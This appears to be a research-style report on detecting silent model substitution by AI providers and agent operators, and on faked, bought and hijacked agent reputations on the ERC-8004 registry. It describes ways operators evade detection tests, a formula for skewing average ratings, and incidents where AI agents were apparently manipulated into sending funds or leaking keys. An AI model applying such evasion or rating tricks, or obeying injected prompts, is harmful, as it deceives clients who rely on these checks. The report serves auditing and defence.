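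Cai and colleagues tried to detect quantised copies with an older method called model equality testing. It counts how often two replies have the same token, a word or piece of a word, in the same position. If replies from the service and the trusted copy resemble each other less than replies within each group do, the models probably differ. For smaller models, the test detected the swap less than 20 per cent of the time, even when the quantised copy produced every reply. It did better with larger models, but when the copy produced only a fifth of the replies, the detection rate fell to about 5 per cent, the same as the false-alarm rate.

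A client could also run a standard benchmark on the service and compare its scores with the published ones. This works for a big drop in ability, but quantised copies scored almost the same as the originals. Llama-3-70B got 78.2 per cent on a broad knowledge test and its quantised copy got 77.8, and the copy did better on a set of hard science questions. An operator can also blame a low score on the temperature setting if clients don't know what it was. Because standard benchmarks are public, an operator who recognised the questions could use the genuine model to answer only those.

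The most sensitive test compares the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next token. The same model should produce nearly the same numbers every time, so even quantisation is detectable. Cai and colleagues found this the strongest of the software methods, but it requires a copy of the named model for comparison, so it can't be used for models whose developers keep them private. It also needs the provider's help, and in March 2025 four of the 11 providers they listed gave out no token probabilities. Hardware and software differences also shift the numbers a little. A client without the probabilities can't rely on exact text matches instead. When commercial services were asked for the most likely token at every step, their output never exactly matched that of the researchers' own copies across 100 requests.

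Cai and colleagues concluded that no software test was reliable against a determined operator, and looked to proof by hardware instead.

### When only some jobs go to the cheaper model

An operator does not have to replace the model on every job. If a share ε of requests goes to a substitute, the client faces a mixture:

P_served = (1 − ε) P_named + ε P_substitute

If 10 per cent of requests are sent at random to the substitute, the chance that none of 20 test requests reaches it is 0.9²⁰, or about 12 per cent. In the other 88 per cent of cases, the client receives at least one of the substitute's replies but may not recognise it, because a competent substitute mostly writes ordinary answers.

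If 30 per cent of the substitute's replies look odd for the named model, and 2 per cent of the named model's own do, then sending one request in ten to the substitute raises the share of odd replies from 2 to 4.8 per cent. To keep false alarms below 5 per cent, a client who sends 20 requests can raise an alarm only after at least three odd replies, and the swap produces that many only 7 per cent of the time. With 200 requests the threshold is eight odd replies, and the test detects the swap 75 per cent of the time.

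Ratings are no better at exposing such a swap. In the contract reviewer example, the good model scores 96 and the cheap one 40, so the mixture averages 90.4 and the operator could stay above the cut-off of 90 indefinitely.

Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, count odd replies in a test called IRIS, which requests random numbers and strings. The count can also show how much of the traffic the operator has diverted. If a share f of all replies looks odd, compared with a for the named model and q for the substitute, then

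ε ≈ (f − a) / (q − a)

In the example, the estimate is (0.048 − 0.02) / (0.30 − 0.02), or 10 per cent. The estimate works only if the tester already has samples from the substitute. With 30 per cent of replies swapped, IRIS caught the swap 85 per cent of the time on average, with a false-alarm rate of 1.7 per cent. That average covers only pairs of models that earlier measurements showed were far enough apart.

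Some substitutes are much harder to detect than others. For each model they tested, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *What the Middleman Delivers*, chose 25 questions that the official version usually answered correctly and cheaper models often missed. They then simulated partial swaps by mixing the models' real answers. When the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 supplied a tenth of Claude Opus 5's answers, the test detected the swap in 94 per cent of simulations. When the cheaper GPT-6 Luna supplied a quarter of GPT-6 Astra's answers, the test detected the swap in only 4 per cent of simulations, rising to 78 per cent when Luna supplied half. These figures are probably optimistic, because the researchers used the same substitute answers to choose the questions.

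### Allowing for honest differences

Two honest providers can serve the same model and still produce different text, for example because they use different temperatures or standing instructions. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service? (2026)* therefore treats a hosted model as a bundle that includes the model version, provider, context limits and date of measurement. Zhang and colleagues ran IRIS on 15 pairs of providers offering the same model, and it flagged 14 of them. They attributed this to quantisation and differences in low-level software.

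Whether such a result counts as a false alarm depends on what the provider promised. Cai and colleagues treat undisclosed quantisation as a kind of substitution. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) accepts several levels of quantisation as honest, along with a range of temperatures, standing instructions and penalties for repeated words. Its test checks whether any of these accepted setups could explain the replies.

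It relies on surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gives to a token. The less likely the token, the higher its surprisal. The tester needs a copy of the named model and takes three steps:

1. Run each reply through the copy and compare its total surprisal with what the copy would expect from its own writing. The score is z = (actual total − expected total) / standard deviation. If the expected total is 25 and the standard deviation is 5, a reply with a total of 41 scores 3.2.
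2. Find the temperature at which the scores of all the replies add up as nearly as possible to zero.
3. Count the replies that still score above 3, and raise the alarm if there are more than the honest arrangements would normally produce.

The second step separates most honest differences from partial swaps. A provider that runs the model at an unusual temperature shifts all 200 replies together, and adjusting the temperature cancels most of that shift. A 10 per cent swap affects only about 20 replies, some of which still stand out after the adjustment. Mei and colleagues set the limit for the third step by simulating honest audits under 16 to 19 arrangements and using the most lenient result. The limit was five to eight odd replies in 200, depending on the model and reply length.

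On each of 26 honest services from independent providers, the test raised a false alarm in at most 6.9 per cent of audits. Seventeen of the services ran Qwen3.8-27B and nine ran Gemma-4-31B-it. Partial swaps were then built by mixing in real replies from other models. The table gives the test's power when the substitute wrote 10 per cent of 200 replies.

| Named model | Substitute | Power, short replies | Power, long replies |
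|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.8-Flash | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, outside provider | 0.33 | 0.69 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, developer's platform | 0.42 | 0.00 |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | Qwen3.8-27B | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 0.89 | 1.00 |

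Power was at least 0.69 in 13 of the 16 settings. Model equality testing did much worse, catching none of the 10 per cent swaps when Mei and colleagues adjusted it to allow for the same honest arrangements.

All three weak results involve Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release of the named model. The test would therefore be least likely to catch an operator who advertises the new release but still sends some jobs to the old one. Sending 400 requests instead of 200 raised the test's power on short replies from 0.33 to 0.62 in one case and from 0.42 to 0.71 in the other, but the third result stayed at 0.00. The test detected the old model fairly easily in long replies from one provider but failed to detect it in long replies from another, so its power depends on who hosts the substitute as well as which model it is.

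The test can also flag an honest provider if its list of honest arrangements leaves out the one that provider uses. If the list had omitted penalties for repetition, the test would have flagged the Qwen developer's own service in 27 per cent of audits of short replies. It flagged one provider that openly adds its own standing instructions in 79 per cent of audits with short replies and 99 per cent with long ones, although nothing suggests that this provider had swapped the model.

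### What resellers served

Field audits apply such tests to services whose actual models are unknown. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied "shadow APIs", unofficial services that resell access to well-known models, often in countries where the developers do not sell it. They found 17 shadow APIs used in 187 research papers. Individuals who did not clearly identify themselves ran 15 of the services.

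Between September and December 2025, the researchers tested eight models at each of three popular services with LLMmap, a fingerprinting tool that sends a fixed set of questions and finds the closest match in a library of known models. In 11 of the 24 cases, the closest match was a different model from the one the service named. In another three, the name matched, but the replies were unusually far from the official model's. In tests on services the researchers had set up themselves, the tool wrongly flagged honest ones 3 per cent of the time and missed 5 per cent of swaps, so tool error alone is unlikely to explain the 11 mismatches.

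Some of the mismatches look like plain cheating. Two services claimed to sell GPT-5, but their replies most resembled those of GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model. But in four of the 11 cases, the closest match was a newer or larger model than the one named, such as GPT-5 in place of GPT-5-mini. A reseller might make such a swap for convenience, or the tool may have confused two closely related models.

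Lin and colleagues tested ten commercial gateways with 55 questions on mathematics, science, recent events and geography, and trained classifiers on features of the replies such as correctness, length and number of reasoning steps. The classifier recognised 97 per cent of GPT-5 replies from the official service. At the nine gateways that offered GPT-5, it recognised between 13 and 97 per cent of replies, and less than half at three of them. At one gateway, it recognised 48 per cent. If the classifier never mistook another model's reply for GPT-5's, that would mean another model wrote about half of that gateway's replies, though altered instructions or settings could also have lowered the figure.

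In the most recent audit, which covers newer models, Wu and colleagues compared 20 relays selling GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 or both with the official services. Nine relays differed noticeably on at least one model. At the worst relay, the model sold as Claude Opus 5 answered 41 per cent of the questions correctly, compared with 100 per cent at the official service. Ten of the 20 relays charged less than the official price, including seven of the nine that differed. That suggests cheaper relays are riskier, but with so few relays the difference could be chance (p = 0.07), and Zhang and colleagues found no link between price and loss of accuracy in their sample.

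Wu and colleagues repeated the test 11 to 18 days later on 35 combinations of relay and model, and seven had gained or lost a flag. Some relays may have changed what they served, but the researchers never retested an official service against itself in the same way, so they cannot tell how many of the seven changes came from the test itself. A relay could also switch models after passing the test.

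None of these studies sampled services at random, and each used a different test, so their results cannot be combined into a rate for the whole market. They do show that services offering a model by name often behave differently from the official one. An agent's owner who buys from a reseller could therefore swap the agent's model without knowing it.

### Testing an agent instead of a model

A tester can learn much less from an agent than from a plain model. Tallyman accepts invoices, so it may answer a request for a random number with only an error message. Its prompts set the tone of every report, its tools may do the arithmetic, and a template may fix the layout, so the importer sees little of the model's own style. If Tallyman keeps a record of past jobs, sending the same invoice 50 times could produce 50 copies of the first answer. Miao and colleagues warn that even for a plain model,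 their test cannot tell a swap from added tools or document searches. An operator's improvements to Tallyman's prompt could set off the same alarm as the provider's own standing instructions.

Price is another obstacle. The 250 requests that cost less than five cents at a model API would cost $500 at Tallyman's rate of $2 a job. A marketplace could spread the cost over many clients, but a small importer would be unlikely to pay $500 to check a $2 service.

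The bigger problem is that the importer has nothing to compare Tallyman with. Tests for model APIs compare the API with an official service or a downloaded copy of the model, but Tallyman's combination of model, prompts, memory and tools exists only on its operator's machines. The importer could save Tallyman's answers to a set of invoices and send the same invoices again each month. This would show changes since the first test, but Tallyman earned its ratings before then. If Ines replaced the model a week before the first test, the saved answers would come from the substitute.

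Repeated checks also produce more false alarms. If a test wrongly flags an honest agent 5 per cent of the time, there is a 46 per cent chance that it will do so at least once in 12 independent monthly checks. Even a perfectly accurate test would flag every honest upgrade, because it detects any change of model, whatever the reason.

Confirming a model's identity can also be a poor way to judge the quality of its work. Across the 24 cases in the shadow-API audit, Zhang and colleagues found that a mismatched fingerprint did not predict a loss of accuracy. The two services whose GPT-5 resembled a small free model scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the official one on a mathematics exam. Gemini-2.5-flash passed the fingerprint check at all three services, but its accuracy on medical questions was about 37 per cent, compared with 84 per cent at the official service. The researchers suspect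 that the services ran the genuine model but cut its reasoning short to save money. When they excluded those three cases, a mismatch was associated with a loss of about 8 points, though the evidence was borderline.

The importer could test the work by slipping in invoices with overcharges it already knows about. Suppose Tallyman used to catch 96 per cent of them, and the importer sends 20 and complains if Tallyman misses three or more. The test would cost $40 and detect a fall to 80 per cent about four times in five, but the importer would wrongly complain about an unchanged agent 4 per cent of the time. The importer would not need to know which model was running or have a copy of the old one. A partial swap would be much harder to find. If only a tenth of the jobs went to the weaker system, 20 invoices would expose it about one time in ten.

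## What measurements of agent registries show

The importer can test only the agents it hires, but researchers can use a public registry to count every agent's registrations, ratings and transfers. Xiong and colleagues counted these for ERC-8004 on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base up to 13 May 2026. Most of the 173,473 registrations were placeholders or copies of a template. The study treated an agent as functional if it had a valid registration file that declared at least one service.

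| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registrations | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Valid file and a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Rated agents | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left once flagged ones are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of submitting a rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

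Those shares amount to roughly 12,000 agents that a client could try to hire. Fewer could probably do a job, because an owner can declare a service without running one. On Ethereum, 53 per cent of entries had no address for a registration file. On BNB Smart Chain, about four in five entries had a valid file, but roughly half of all agents there shared one stock description of a trading agent.

The running count in Lehmann's *AI Agents in the Ethereum Ecosystem (ERC-8004)* (2026) had reached 1,172,447 registrations by November 2026. Only 87,754, or 7.5 per cent, had a valid file that software could retrieve. In May, the share with a valid file was about 28 per cent on Ethereum and Base combined. Registrations seem to have grown much faster than usable agents, though the comparison is rough because Lehmann's count adds ten other chains and leaves out BNB Smart Chain.

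### Why transfer counts don't measure resale

Transfers between accounts may indicate how often owners sell their agents. *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* (Liu, 2026) records the first 10,000 such agents, which all appeared within eight hours on 29 January. Over the next two weeks, 1,816 of them moved to another account at least once, in 1,961 transfers. If these were sales, owners sold almost one in five agents in that time.

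The timing suggests that most of the transfers were not sales of established reputations. About 83 per cent took place within 33 hours of the first registration, when few agents could have earned a reputation worth paying for. At least 1,671 of the 1,816 transferred agents moved only once. By April, 394 accounts held all 10,000 agents, so some of the transfers may have been owners moving batches of tokens between their own accounts.

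On Base, Xiong and colleagues found a second platform, Execution Market, that hands out identities much as Nookplot does. Its account sent 125 of its 194 tokens to 40 addresses. Adding the 6,909 tokens that Nookplot passed on gives more than three times as many transfers as Liu recorded on Ethereum. Brickken warns customers that such a handover is irreversible, because the platform can then no longer act as the agent's owner.

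A raw transfer count therefore mostly shows how platforms distribute identities. Mafrur and Khusumanegara (2026) reanalysed Liu's data in *From Agent Identity to Agent Economy* and likewise caution that a transfer may come from an operator, a script, a marketplace or infrastructure. The count can also miss changes of control when a contract holds the identity token and links it to something else, as the Olas project does with 605 identities on Base.

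Measuring resale requires knowing whether the new owner paid and whether the agent had ratings before the transfer. Liu's tables omit transfer prices and rating dates. Xiong and colleagues collected dated transfers and ratings on all three chains, but they don't report the total number of transfers or any sale prices. No published count of paid transfers of rated agents has turned up, from these studies or from a marketplace, so the rate of identity resale is unknown.

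A researcher could start to look for sales of rated agents in existing data. They could take every transfer of an agent that already had ratings, exclude transfers from platforms or between accounts with the same funder, and check whether money moved in the opposite direction in the same transaction. This method would miss sales paid for by bank transfer, and it could count sham sales, in which owners buy their own tokens to advertise a high price.

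Similarly, the evidence on registration files doesn't show how many owners changed a file after building up a good score, because Xiong and colleagues didn't match changes to ratings. They found that 14.9 per cent of agents on Base changed the address of their file after registration, compared with 1.4 per cent on Ethereum and 0.8 per cent on BNB Smart Chain. Many of these changes were probably made by owners finishing the setup, since 77 per cent of all later updates came within a day of registration. Only about 1,600 agents on Base had any logged owner activity after the first day, including harmless replies to reviews. The researchers also downloaded each file only once, at the end of the period, so they would not have seen an earlier edit to a file whose web address stayed the same.

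### How much reputation there is to buy

No agent in the three-chain study had a record as long as Tallyman's. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings, and rated agents averaged 2 on Ethereum, 4.3 on Base and 6.8 on BNB Smart Chain. A long record can also come from very few clients. On Base, one reviewer rated the same agent 1,181 times.

To find coordinated reviewers, Xiong and colleagues traced the account that first sent money to each reviewer's wallet and flagged reviewers as a group if several led back to the same source. On Base, for example, one operator funded 80 wallets, each of which gave ten agents a score of 100. Seventy-nine of the wallets made no further transactions.

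A shared funder suggests that wallets are linked but doesn't prove it, since two strangers who withdraw money from the same exchange may look connected. A careful cheat can also avoid this signal by funding each wallet from a different place. Coordinated ratings aren't always favourable. On BNB Smart Chain, 20 linked reviewers wrote 74 per cent of all ratings, and their usual score was 70. For agents there that also had unflagged ratings, removing the flagged ones typically raised the score. But on Ethereum, the flagged ratings helped the agents that clients were most likely to hire. Among functional agents with both kinds of rating, removing the flagged ones lowered the median agent's score by 15.9 points.

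The study's breakdown by type of agent gives a rough idea of how many reputations might be worth buying. Across the three chains, 5,267 functional agents had ratings. After the researchers removed flagged ratings, 1,231 of these agents still had at least one, which is about one in every 140 registrations.

Other counts on Ethereum are just as low. Mafrur and Khusumanegara found that 628 of the first 10,000 agents had ratings, but only 18 had them from more than one client. One client had written 645 of the 980 ratings, nearly all under tags for trust or "liveness" (whether an agent is running). Such a rating would be little evidence of how well Tallyman reads a contract. OB-David's *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?* covers about 34,000 agents registered on Ethereum by 9 June 2026. About 95 per cent had no client on record, and 35 had more than four.

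A buyer may not learn much about an agent from its score, even when several clients have rated it. Xiong and colleagues compared 159 agents that had ratings on both BNB Smart Chain and Base and found almost no correlation between the two scores. Nearly all of these agents scored between 90 and 100 on BNB Smart Chain, so there was little variation to compare. Still, if a buyer pays for the higher of two scores, the difference might come from the rating habits of that chain's reviewers.

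The amounts also look small. Among agents on Base whose income the researchers could trace, the median had received $0.70 and the mean was $16.74. The real figures are higher, because the study left out escrow payments and payments to wallets shared by several agents. By comparison, Tallyman's 1,900 jobs at $2 each would have brought in $3,800. The owner of an agent with $0.70 of recorded income has little to offer a buyer beyond the chance that the agent will do better later.

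### When buying a name beats faking one

The contract reviewer with 2,400 ratings was worth up to $1,445 to a buyer who planned to exploit its reputation until it was ruined. At the median price on Base, that buyer could fake 2,400 ratings for about $6.50. Even on Ethereum, they would cost only $132, and a single account could submit them all.

One rating may be enough if a client relies on the plain average. The registry accepts values far outside the range from 0 to 100, so one extreme value can move the average of n ratings from m to any target τ. Xiong and colleagues give the value needed as

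v = (n + 1)τ − nm

An agent with 100 ratings averaging 40 could therefore reach 96 with a single rating of 5,696. A rival could drag Tallyman's average down to zero with a rating of −182,400. Websites that ignore scores above 100 or below zero block this trick, but not many ordinary fake ratings submitted together.

A sensible buyer pays no more for an agent's reputation than it would cost to fake an equally convincing one. Where clients treat all ratings alike, faking one costs only a few dollars, so buying an identity from a retiring owner for its ratings makes sense only where clients give less weight to ratings that are cheap to fake. A buyer may still want the agent's software or customer list.

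Suppose clients counted a rating only if the reviewer had verifiably paid $2 for a job. The cheat could hire its own agent and get the money back, minus the marketplace's fee. If the fee were 10 per cent, 2,400 fake jobs would cost $480, so the buyer might offer that much for the contract reviewer's name. If clients also wanted ratings spread over two years, faking the record would take two years. A buyer in a hurry might then pay close to the full $1,445, because buying an existing name would be the only quick way to get a two-year record.

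Better defences against fake reviews could therefore increase identity resale. Xiong and colleagues recommend tying each rating to a verifiable payment or task, and making a score more expensive to influence when more money depends on it. These changes would help clients a great deal, but would also make honest records like Tallyman's more valuable to a cheat. Fake reviews are now so cheap that they probably hold down the price of identities with genuine records.

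Few ratings would pass such a test today. Depending on the chain, 98.7 to 100 per cent of ratings had neither a proof of payment nor a link to a task. On Base, 94 per cent of reviewers had never made the kind of payment that agents there usually accept. Merely asking reviewers for proof wouldn't help, because the registry doesn't check it. Flagged reviewers wrote 92.6 per cent of the ratings on Base that claimed a payment, the same share as among ratings with no such evidence.

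Some websites already discount ratings in different ways. Quicknode's explorer lists an agent on Base with five ratings from five clients, averaging 89.4 for accuracy. None of the ratings count towards the agent's score, because they fail the explorer's rules on tags or values. The agent still gets 41 out of 100, entirely from the parts of the formula that measure reliability and the absence of fake reviewers. This filter would hardly make a fake record harder to create, since a cheat can choose an approved tag.

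RNWY's explorer makes reputations harder to fake by removing coordinated reviews. It also adds up warning signs for each agent, giving the most weight to reviewers who share a funder. Two such reviewers are enough for an "elevated" warning. One agent with that warning had apparently changed hands six times, and every wallet that reviewed it was less than two weeks old when it did so. RNWY also considers whether an agent has kept the same owner. A website that discounted fake reviews without checking for changes of owner would encourage cheats to buy established names, since they would not expect clients to notice.

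### Changes that leave no trace on the ledger

None of these datasets can be used to count key sales, because selling a key leaves the registry entry unchanged. After a sale, the account might start making transactions at different hours or sending its income somewhere new, but a change of staff could have the same effect.

Researchers can't use the datasets to count model swaps or prompt changes either. Their effects could in principle show up in later ratings, but an observer would need about 210 checked jobs to notice the switch from Gemma to GLM. The average rated agent has fewer than seven ratings, and most of those come from reviewers who may never have used it.

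One reader discussing OB-David's study argued that a blockchain records only part of the trust between agents and clients, because most of their dealings happen elsewhere. A busy agent with regular customers may have no ratings, and its operator may have changed the model several times. A lack of recorded swaps therefore isn't evidence that swaps are rare.

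## Cases of sold, hijacked and silently changed identities

Users, journalists and security researchers have documented individual cases of what new owners do with the names they buy, and of what happens to clients when an operator changes a model. Registry data can't show either. All the sales described here involved older products such as browser extensions and auction accounts, so they are only analogies for the sale of a rated AI agent. Most of the thefts and silent changes involved AI systems directly.

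### Software bought for its users

The Great Suspender, a free Chrome extension with about two million users, saved memory by pausing idle tabs. *Malware in open-source web extensions* (McConnell, 2021) recounts that its creator, Dean Oemcke, decided to stop maintaining it in June 2020. He transferred its Chrome store listing to a new maintainer, whom he did not identify, and mentioned a purchase. The extension kept its name and users.

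The buyer did nothing unusual for about four months, until a new version came out in October. CNCF TAG Security's *The Great Suspender*, an entry in a catalogue of attacks on software suppliers, lists the signs that made some users suspicious: the release did not match the public source code, the list of changes had no new entry, and the privacy policy did not mention the new maintainer.

A few users found that the extension was running a script from a web address that resembled the name of a legitimate analytics service. The script could apparently read and alter what people sent to websites. McConnell and the others never confirmed what it did, partly because the server sent a harmless version to anyone who visited it directly.

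Google removed the extension on 4 February 2021, about four months after the bad release. According to Dark Reading's *Malicious Code Injected via Google Chrome Extension Highlights App Risks*, Microsoft had removed it from the store for its Edge browser in November, although CNCF TAG Security still found it there in February. McConnell thinks the delay was partly because the people who noticed were outraged for a while, perhaps reported the problem to Google, then switched to a safe copy and stopped following the discussion. A client who caught Tallyman missing an overcharge might likewise just hire another agent.

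After a month, the buyer also released a version without the malicious code. Most users kept the malicious version, apparently because it had switched off automatic updates. Anyone who inspected only the latest release would have missed the code still running in most users' browsers.

A later buyer moved much faster. QuickLens, a Chrome extension for searching images on the screen, had about 7,000 users. The Hacker News (2026) reports that its developer listed it for sale in October 2025, two days after publishing it. The owner named in the Chrome store changed on 1 February 2026, and 16 days later an update began running code from an outside server in users' browsers. The extension still worked, so users had little reason to suspect anything. John Tuckner of Annex Security, who analysed the extension, found that the harmful code never appeared in its own files.

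Another researcher found similar code in ShotBird, a screenshot extension with 800 users. ShotBird came from the same developer and had also just been sold. The code showed fake update messages and could capture whatever people typed, including passwords and card details. The researcher confirmed that malicious code had run on at least one computer. ShotBird had received a "Featured" badge in the Chrome store about a year before the sale, so the badge was evidence about the first developer's work, just as Tallyman's ratings are evidence about Ines's.

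The largest of these cases involved a real business in decline. Three developers in India had spent about ten years building more than 30 free plugins for WordPress, a program for running websites. Austin Ginder, who looks after WordPress sites for clients, reconstructed what happened next in anchor.host's *Someone Bought 30 WordPress Plugins and Planted a Backdoor*:

- **Late 2024:** Revenue had fallen by 35 to 45 per cent, and one of the founders listed the business, Essential Plugin, on Flippa, a marketplace for online businesses.
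- **Early 2025:** A buyer known only as "Kris" paid a six-figure sum.
- **8 August 2025:** The buyer's first update added a backdoor, which is hidden code that lets an outsider take control. The release notes described the update as a compatibility check.
- **5–6 April 2026:** The backdoor went into use. Affected websites began to show spam to Google's search crawler, but not to their owners.
- **7 April 2026:** WordPress.org, which distributes the plugins, closed all 31 listings.

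Wordfence (2026), a WordPress security company, also attributes the backdoor to a malicious buyer and credits outside researchers in its notice. In *The WordPress Plugin You Trusted Was Sold to an Attacker*, Taylor (2026) counted 26 backdoored plugins, slightly fewer than WordPress.org closed.

Flippa had published an article about the sale, which said the plugins were downloaded more than 800 times a day. But according to anchor.host, WordPress.org neither reviews a change of owner nor tells users about one, so a site owner would have had to look for the news. The ERC-8004 log has the same weakness, because it records a transfer without notifying any client.

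The day after the listings were closed, WordPress.org forced an update onto affected sites, but the update left behind spam code that the attacker had already added to another file. Malicious instructions could similarly remain in an agent's memory. If a bad owner planted one in Tallyman's notes, restoring the old model would not remove it.

In several of these cases, the name came from an owner who was tired of the work or retiring. Hugo Xu sold Nano Defender, a companion to his ad blocker with more than 200,000 users, because maintaining the two had become too much work. McConnell says the buyers immediately began collecting users' data. Many other owners might sell too. Krebs on Security (2021) reported that developers had effectively abandoned more than 100,000 Chrome extensions.

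A decline in business may also favour dishonest buyers. Essential Plugin's revenue had fallen by more than a third, which would have made it worth less to an honest buyer. A buyer who wanted to spread spam would have cared about how many websites had the plugins installed. Reaching people this way can be cheap. In 2017, according to anchor.host, a buyer paid $15,000 (7.5 cents an installation) for Display Widgets, which had 200,000 installations, and used the plugin to advertise payday loans.

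npm, which runs a large public library of software packages, describes two handovers, and the one known to be harmful did not involve a sale. The maintainer of koa-router offered the package for sale, and npm replied that this broke its terms. The package went to a new maintainer anyway, and npm knew of no malicious code in it afterwards. The maintainers of event-stream gave control of that package to another person, who then acted in bad faith. A rule against selling would not have covered that handover.

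The shortest gap between a handover and an attack was one day. Arch Linux, an operating system, has a repository where volunteers can adopt packages that others have given up. In *Malicious commits*, a message to an Arch mailing list, a maintainer says he gave up a package called pypiserver one day and a new user adopted it the next. The new user immediately added a harmful installation step and made the change look like the former maintainer's work. The former maintainer noticed the same day and warned others. MTu08 (2026), a forum user, put the number of infected packages at around 1,700 in *Solution to the AUR crisis*, but this figure is unverified.

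Nobody can adopt an ERC-8004 token like this, because moving it requires the owner's key. But if Ines retired and let her web domain lapse, a stranger could register the domain and receive any invoices that clients still sent there.

These software cases probably overstate how quickly a malicious buyer could harm an agent's clients. An extension or plugin is already installed, so an update can reach thousands of people without any further decision from them. The buyer of Tallyman would have to wait for clients to send the next job. But clients whose software sent every invoice automatically would be nearly as exposed as the users of an extension.

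### Ratings and accounts for sale on eBay

Buyers and sellers on eBay could rate each other after a sale, so they could trade ratings as well as goods. *Some eBay Users Abuse Auction Site's Feedback System, Professor Finds* (2007), a summary from the University of California, Berkeley, describes how John Morgan and Jennifer Brown measured this trade. Between June and December 2005, they found 6,526 listings by 526 sellers for nearly worthless items, apparently meant to raise ratings. More than three quarters sold. Most had a fixed price of one cent, so the seller lost 29 cents on each sale after eBay's fees.

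At 29 cents each, a record of 2,400 ratings would have cost $696. That is more than 100 times what the same number of fake ratings would cost at the median price on Base.

One seller's case shows how a record like this can mislead. He posted 304 of these offers, lost $87.64 on them and reached a rating of 598. He then tried to sell several pieces of undeveloped land, with opening bids from $2,200 to $6,000. All his feedback until then had been positive, but he received no positive feedback for the land deals.

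The missing praise doesn't prove that he cheated anyone. But he kept the same account when he changed his business, so a land buyer who relied on his rating was relying on hundreds of penny sales. Those sales were no evidence of whether he would deliver a valid title.

Other users bought whole accounts. *People are still buying and selling feedback on eBay* (2016), an article in the trade publication ChannelX, reported that people paid for accounts with 100 or 1,000 ratings because they expected to do better than with a new one. ChannelX thought they gained little apart from higher selling limits, and warned that an inexperienced seller who listed thousands of items on the first day would probably ruin the account. The postcard experiment suggests that an established name could be worth somewhat more, but it involved an honest dealer, so it can't show how people who bought accounts treated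 their customers.

### Stolen control of AI agents

Moltbook is a social network for AI agents, which post, vote and build up a public score called karma. On 31 January 2026, researchers at the security company Wiz found that anyone could read and change the site's database. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* says the database held keys for about 1.5 million registered agents, including one with a karma of 502,223. Anyone who copied an agent's key could post and send messages as that agent and benefit from its karma. Another researcher, Jameson O'Reilly, independently found the same fault, and 404 Media reported that it let anyone take control of the site's agents.

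Moltbook's team blocked access to the keys within two hours of Wiz's first message and fixed the remaining faults in just over three. Wiz does not say how long the database had been open or whether anyone else had copied keys from it. The case therefore confirms that thieves could have taken over the agents, but not that any did.

Outsiders could also rewrite existing posts, as Wiz demonstrated by changing one. An attacker could therefore have altered an agent's past statements as well as posted new ones in its name. Even without tampering, a high score was weak evidence about an AI agent. Only about 17,000 people owned the 1.5 million agents, and Gal Nagli of Wiz told Fortune (2026) that nobody could verify whether a post came from an agent or from a person posing as one.

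aixbt is an AI agent that comments on cryptocurrency markets, and traders had followed it closely since its launch in late 2024. The Block's *AI crypto bot AIXBT lost $100,000 worth of ETH* (2025) reports that in March 2025 an attacker gained access to the agent's control dashboard and used it to make the agent send away about 55 ether, then worth around $100,000. The maintainer disclosed the attack the same day, paused the dashboard and moved the keys. Holders of aixbt's own token also lost money, as its price was down by more than 21 per cent that day.

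Accounts of the cause differ. The maintainer said the intruder had used the dashboard to queue two malicious replies, and that nobody had tricked the agent. In posts quoted in Protos' *‘AI’ crypto trading agent, aixbt, hacked for $100K*, the agent said it "got baited into sending" the money, and at one point apparently gave the loss as only 30 ether. OECD's *AI Crypto Bot AIXBT Hacked* (2025), an entry in an AI incident database, mentions both the dashboard and malicious prompts.

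This was a hijack of the agent's controls if the maintainer's account is right, and closer to prompt injection if the agent's is. The Block noted that no detailed technical account was available and did not rule out a scam. The agent's account probably deserves the least weight, since a language model can write a convincing explanation of an event even when it has little information about it.

A later theft lasted longer. Biometric Update's *Google warns AI agents are automating credential theft at unprecedented scale* reports that an attacker found an exposed agent dashboard at METR, an AI research organisation, and got the agent to reveal a key for a paid model service. The attacker used the key for about three weeks, and METR estimated that this use would have cost about $600,000. The agent could presumably keep working normally, which may help explain why the theft lasted so long.

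The aixbt thief took money and the METR thief took computing power, rather than the agent's reputation. The wider trade in stolen AI accounts seems similar, in that buyers and thieves want access to expensive models. Google observed more buyers and sellers of such accounts in 2026, and the average advertised price more than doubled during the year. Cybernews' *AI agents stole API keys to bankroll a month of autonomous cybercrime* describes a campaign whose operators used AI agents to steal keys, then used those keys to run the agents. Amazon disrupted the campaign in November 2026. Such thefts may still damage the rightful owner's reputation, because whatever a thief does with a key appears to be the owner's work.

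Theft can do as much harm as a sale in older software too. The Next Web's *Someone bought 30 WordPress plugins and planted backdoors in all of them* reports that an attacker compromised the update system of Smart Slider 3 Pro, a plugin with more than 800,000 installations, in the same week that WordPress.org closed the Essential Plugin listings. Unlike a sale, a theft leaves behind an owner who wants to stop it. Ines would warn Tallyman's clients if she learned that someone had stolen her key, but after selling to a cheat, she might have no way to reach them and no reason to keep watching.

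### Changes by the same operator

The cases closest to a silent model swap come from large AI companies. In April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, which anyone could download, and promoted it with a high rank on LMArena, a public leaderboard where people pick the better of two answers without knowing which models wrote them. But the ranked model was an unreleased version tuned for conversation.

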